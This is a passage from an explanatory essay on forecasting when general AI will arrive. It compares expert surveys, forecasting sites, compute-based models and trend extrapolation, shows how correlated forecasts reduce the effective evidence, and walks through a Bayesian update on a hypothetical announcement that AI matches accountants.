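Both medians also fell sharply between 2022 and 2023, the first from 2060 to 2047 and the second from 2164 to 2116. The 2023 answers are now three years old and predate reasoning models. They are useful as evidence of how widely informed people disagree, but neither median deserves much weight in a forecast.

Forecasting sites update faster. On Metaculus, the median date for general AI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. These sites need questions that somebody can eventually settle, so they replace "general AI" with a list of conditions a system must meet, sometimes including a robotics test. A list is better than a single task because a system can't satisfy it with a shortcut on one item. It also makes the date depend on the last condition to be met, as with the last of the 20 tasks in the earlier example.

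The conditions may still differ from the forecaster's target. For example, a robotics test can delay the date even though general AI requires only cognitive work. But Sarma and colleagues think that, on the whole, questions that can be settled are narrower than what people mean by general AI, which makes the dates too early. Forecasters on these sites have a good record on short-term questions, but that may not carry over to an event with no precedent.

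One long-range forecast can already be checked. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, favours the optimists, because an event with a 30% chance of happening within 15 years is unlikely to happen in the first two. It is weaker evidence for their forecasts of general AI, since mathematics is among the subjects in which AI has improved fastest.

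### Mixing forecasts that share their data

Sarma and colleagues compare these methods with several others. The table summarises their main points.

| Method | Strength | Weakness | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of researchers | Draws on technical knowledge | Answers depend on wording | 2047 |
| Forecasting sites | React quickly to news | Narrow definitions | about 2033 |
| Models based on computing power | State their assumptions openly | Small changes in assumptions move the date by decades | about 2030, updated from 2050 |
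| Extending measured trends | Uses observed data | Can't foresee a break, and the link to general AI is unclear | depends on the target |
| Companies' investment | Backed by real money | Investors also promote early dates | none |

The models in the third row estimate when training will use enough computing power to match some reference point, typically the human brain. According to the review, nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested these models, and the field as a whole lacks resolved forecasts that would show which forecasters are reliable. The review projected that AI would complete week-long software tasks by the late 2020s on the slower trend, and by late 2026 or early 2027 on the faster one. METR's November result matches the faster trend.

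Several methods have all moved towards earlier dates, which the review cites as a reason for some confidence, but they are less independent than it suggests. The index and METR's horizons test many of the same models, *BRIDGE* uses METR's timings, and the AI Futures model has used both METR's horizons and its assessment of Anthropic. Researchers who answer surveys and people who forecast on Metaculus have seen the same charts. If METR's tasks turned out to be atypical, most of these forecasts would shift together.

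A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n measures have a correlation of r between their errors, averaging them is worth only as much as this number of independent measures:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five trends with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. If each trend gives a date with a typical error of three years, averaging five independent dates would reduce the error to 1.3 years, but averaging these five reduces it only to 2.7. Adding more trends of the same kind hardly helps, since even a thousand would be worth only 1.25 independent ones. One measure from a different source, such as the success rate of agents on companies' own work, improves the forecast more than several new coding benchmarks.

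Forecasters also go wrong by averaging dates from theories that contradict each other, when it is better to average probabilities. Some of the experts in the review expect present methods to reach general AI by the early 2030s if developers keep scaling them up. Others think it will take new methods and arrive in the 2040s or later. Averaging these dates gives the late 2030s, which neither group expects. Suppose instead that a forecaster thinks the two theories are equally likely, and gives general AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2031 under the first and a 10% chance under the second. The combined chance is 30%. The next example starts from this illustrative figure.

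### A full update on one parity result

Suppose in early 2027 a company announces that its new general-purpose model prepares small firms' annual accounts as well as professional accountants. The forecaster had put this task on a list of 20 a year earlier, so hindsight in choosing the task does not weaken the evidence. The forecaster counts general AI as "near" if it arrives by the end of 2031, and starts with a 30% probability that it will, or odds of 0.43.

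The forecaster starts with the audit, for which the company hired 20 accountants with at least five years' experience, gave them their usual software and paid them properly. Senior accountants compared the results without knowing which were the machine's, and preferred the machine's in 49% of 400 judgements. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 54%. The audit does well on most of the earlier checklist, but it used only firms with complete records, whereas real accountants spend much of their time asking clients for missing receipts. The forecaster estimates a 90% probability that the company would have reported this result if its model matched accountants at the whole task, and a 20% probability if it did not.

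Next the forecaster estimates the chance of true parity by this date. It might be 60% if general AI is near and 20% if it is further off, because a company could reach parity by training a model intensively on accounts. Parity is then three times as likely if general AI is near. But the forecaster has only seen an announcement of parity, which could be wrong. The chance of such an announcement is 0.9 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 62% if general AI is near, and 0.9 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 34% if it is further off. The announcement is therefore only about 1.8 times as likely if general AI is near.

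The last adjustment is for evidence already counted. Suppose the model had set a record on the capability index a month earlier, and the 30% already reflects that. Models that score that high usually do well at orderly work with numbers, whether or not general AI is near. Knowing the index score, the forecaster would have put the probability of parity at 75% if general AI is near and 50% if it is not. Repeating the calculation with these figures gives the last row of the table.

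| Evidence as the forecaster treats it | Chance if near | Chance if not near | Ratio | Result, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, taken at face value | 60% | 20% | 3.0 | 56% |
| An announcement that may be wrong | 62% | 34% | 1.8 | 44% |
| The same, given the index record | 73% | 55% | 1.3 | 36% |

The announcement first seemed to justify almost doubling the estimate, but after both corrections it adds six percentage points.

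A single figure of 36% would hide how uncertain the inputs are. The next table varies the starting probability and the ratio.

| Starting probability | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.3 | Ratio 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 25% | 31% |
| 30% | 32% | 36% | 44% |
| 50% | 52% | 57% | 64% |

A forecaster who considers all of these reasonable should report a range of about 20% to 65%. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the starting probability, which better accounting tests would do little to reduce.

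The forecaster should also write down which observations would change the central estimate of 36%, most obviously the result of an independent test on firms with incomplete records. If the test confirmed parity, the estimate would rise only to 39%, because the forecaster already thought the announcement was probably right. If it showed that accountants were still clearly better, the estimate would fall to 18%, below where it started, because AI would not yet have matched humans on a task where it probably should have by now.

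A test of something the model is probably bad at would be more informative. Suppose experienced managers judge how the unchanged model handles a week of a manager's work. The forecaster gives the model a 40% chance of matching people if general AI is near and a 10% chance if it is not. Success would then raise the forecaster's estimate that general AI is near from 36% to 69%, and failure would lower it to 27%.

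Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for reconsidering long timelines: AI that completes software projects of several weeks unaided, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. At METR's latest pace, the 50% horizon would reach three working weeks around May 2027. Since the trend already predicts this, a forecast should change much only if the horizon is still below three weeks at the end of 2027, in which case it should move later.
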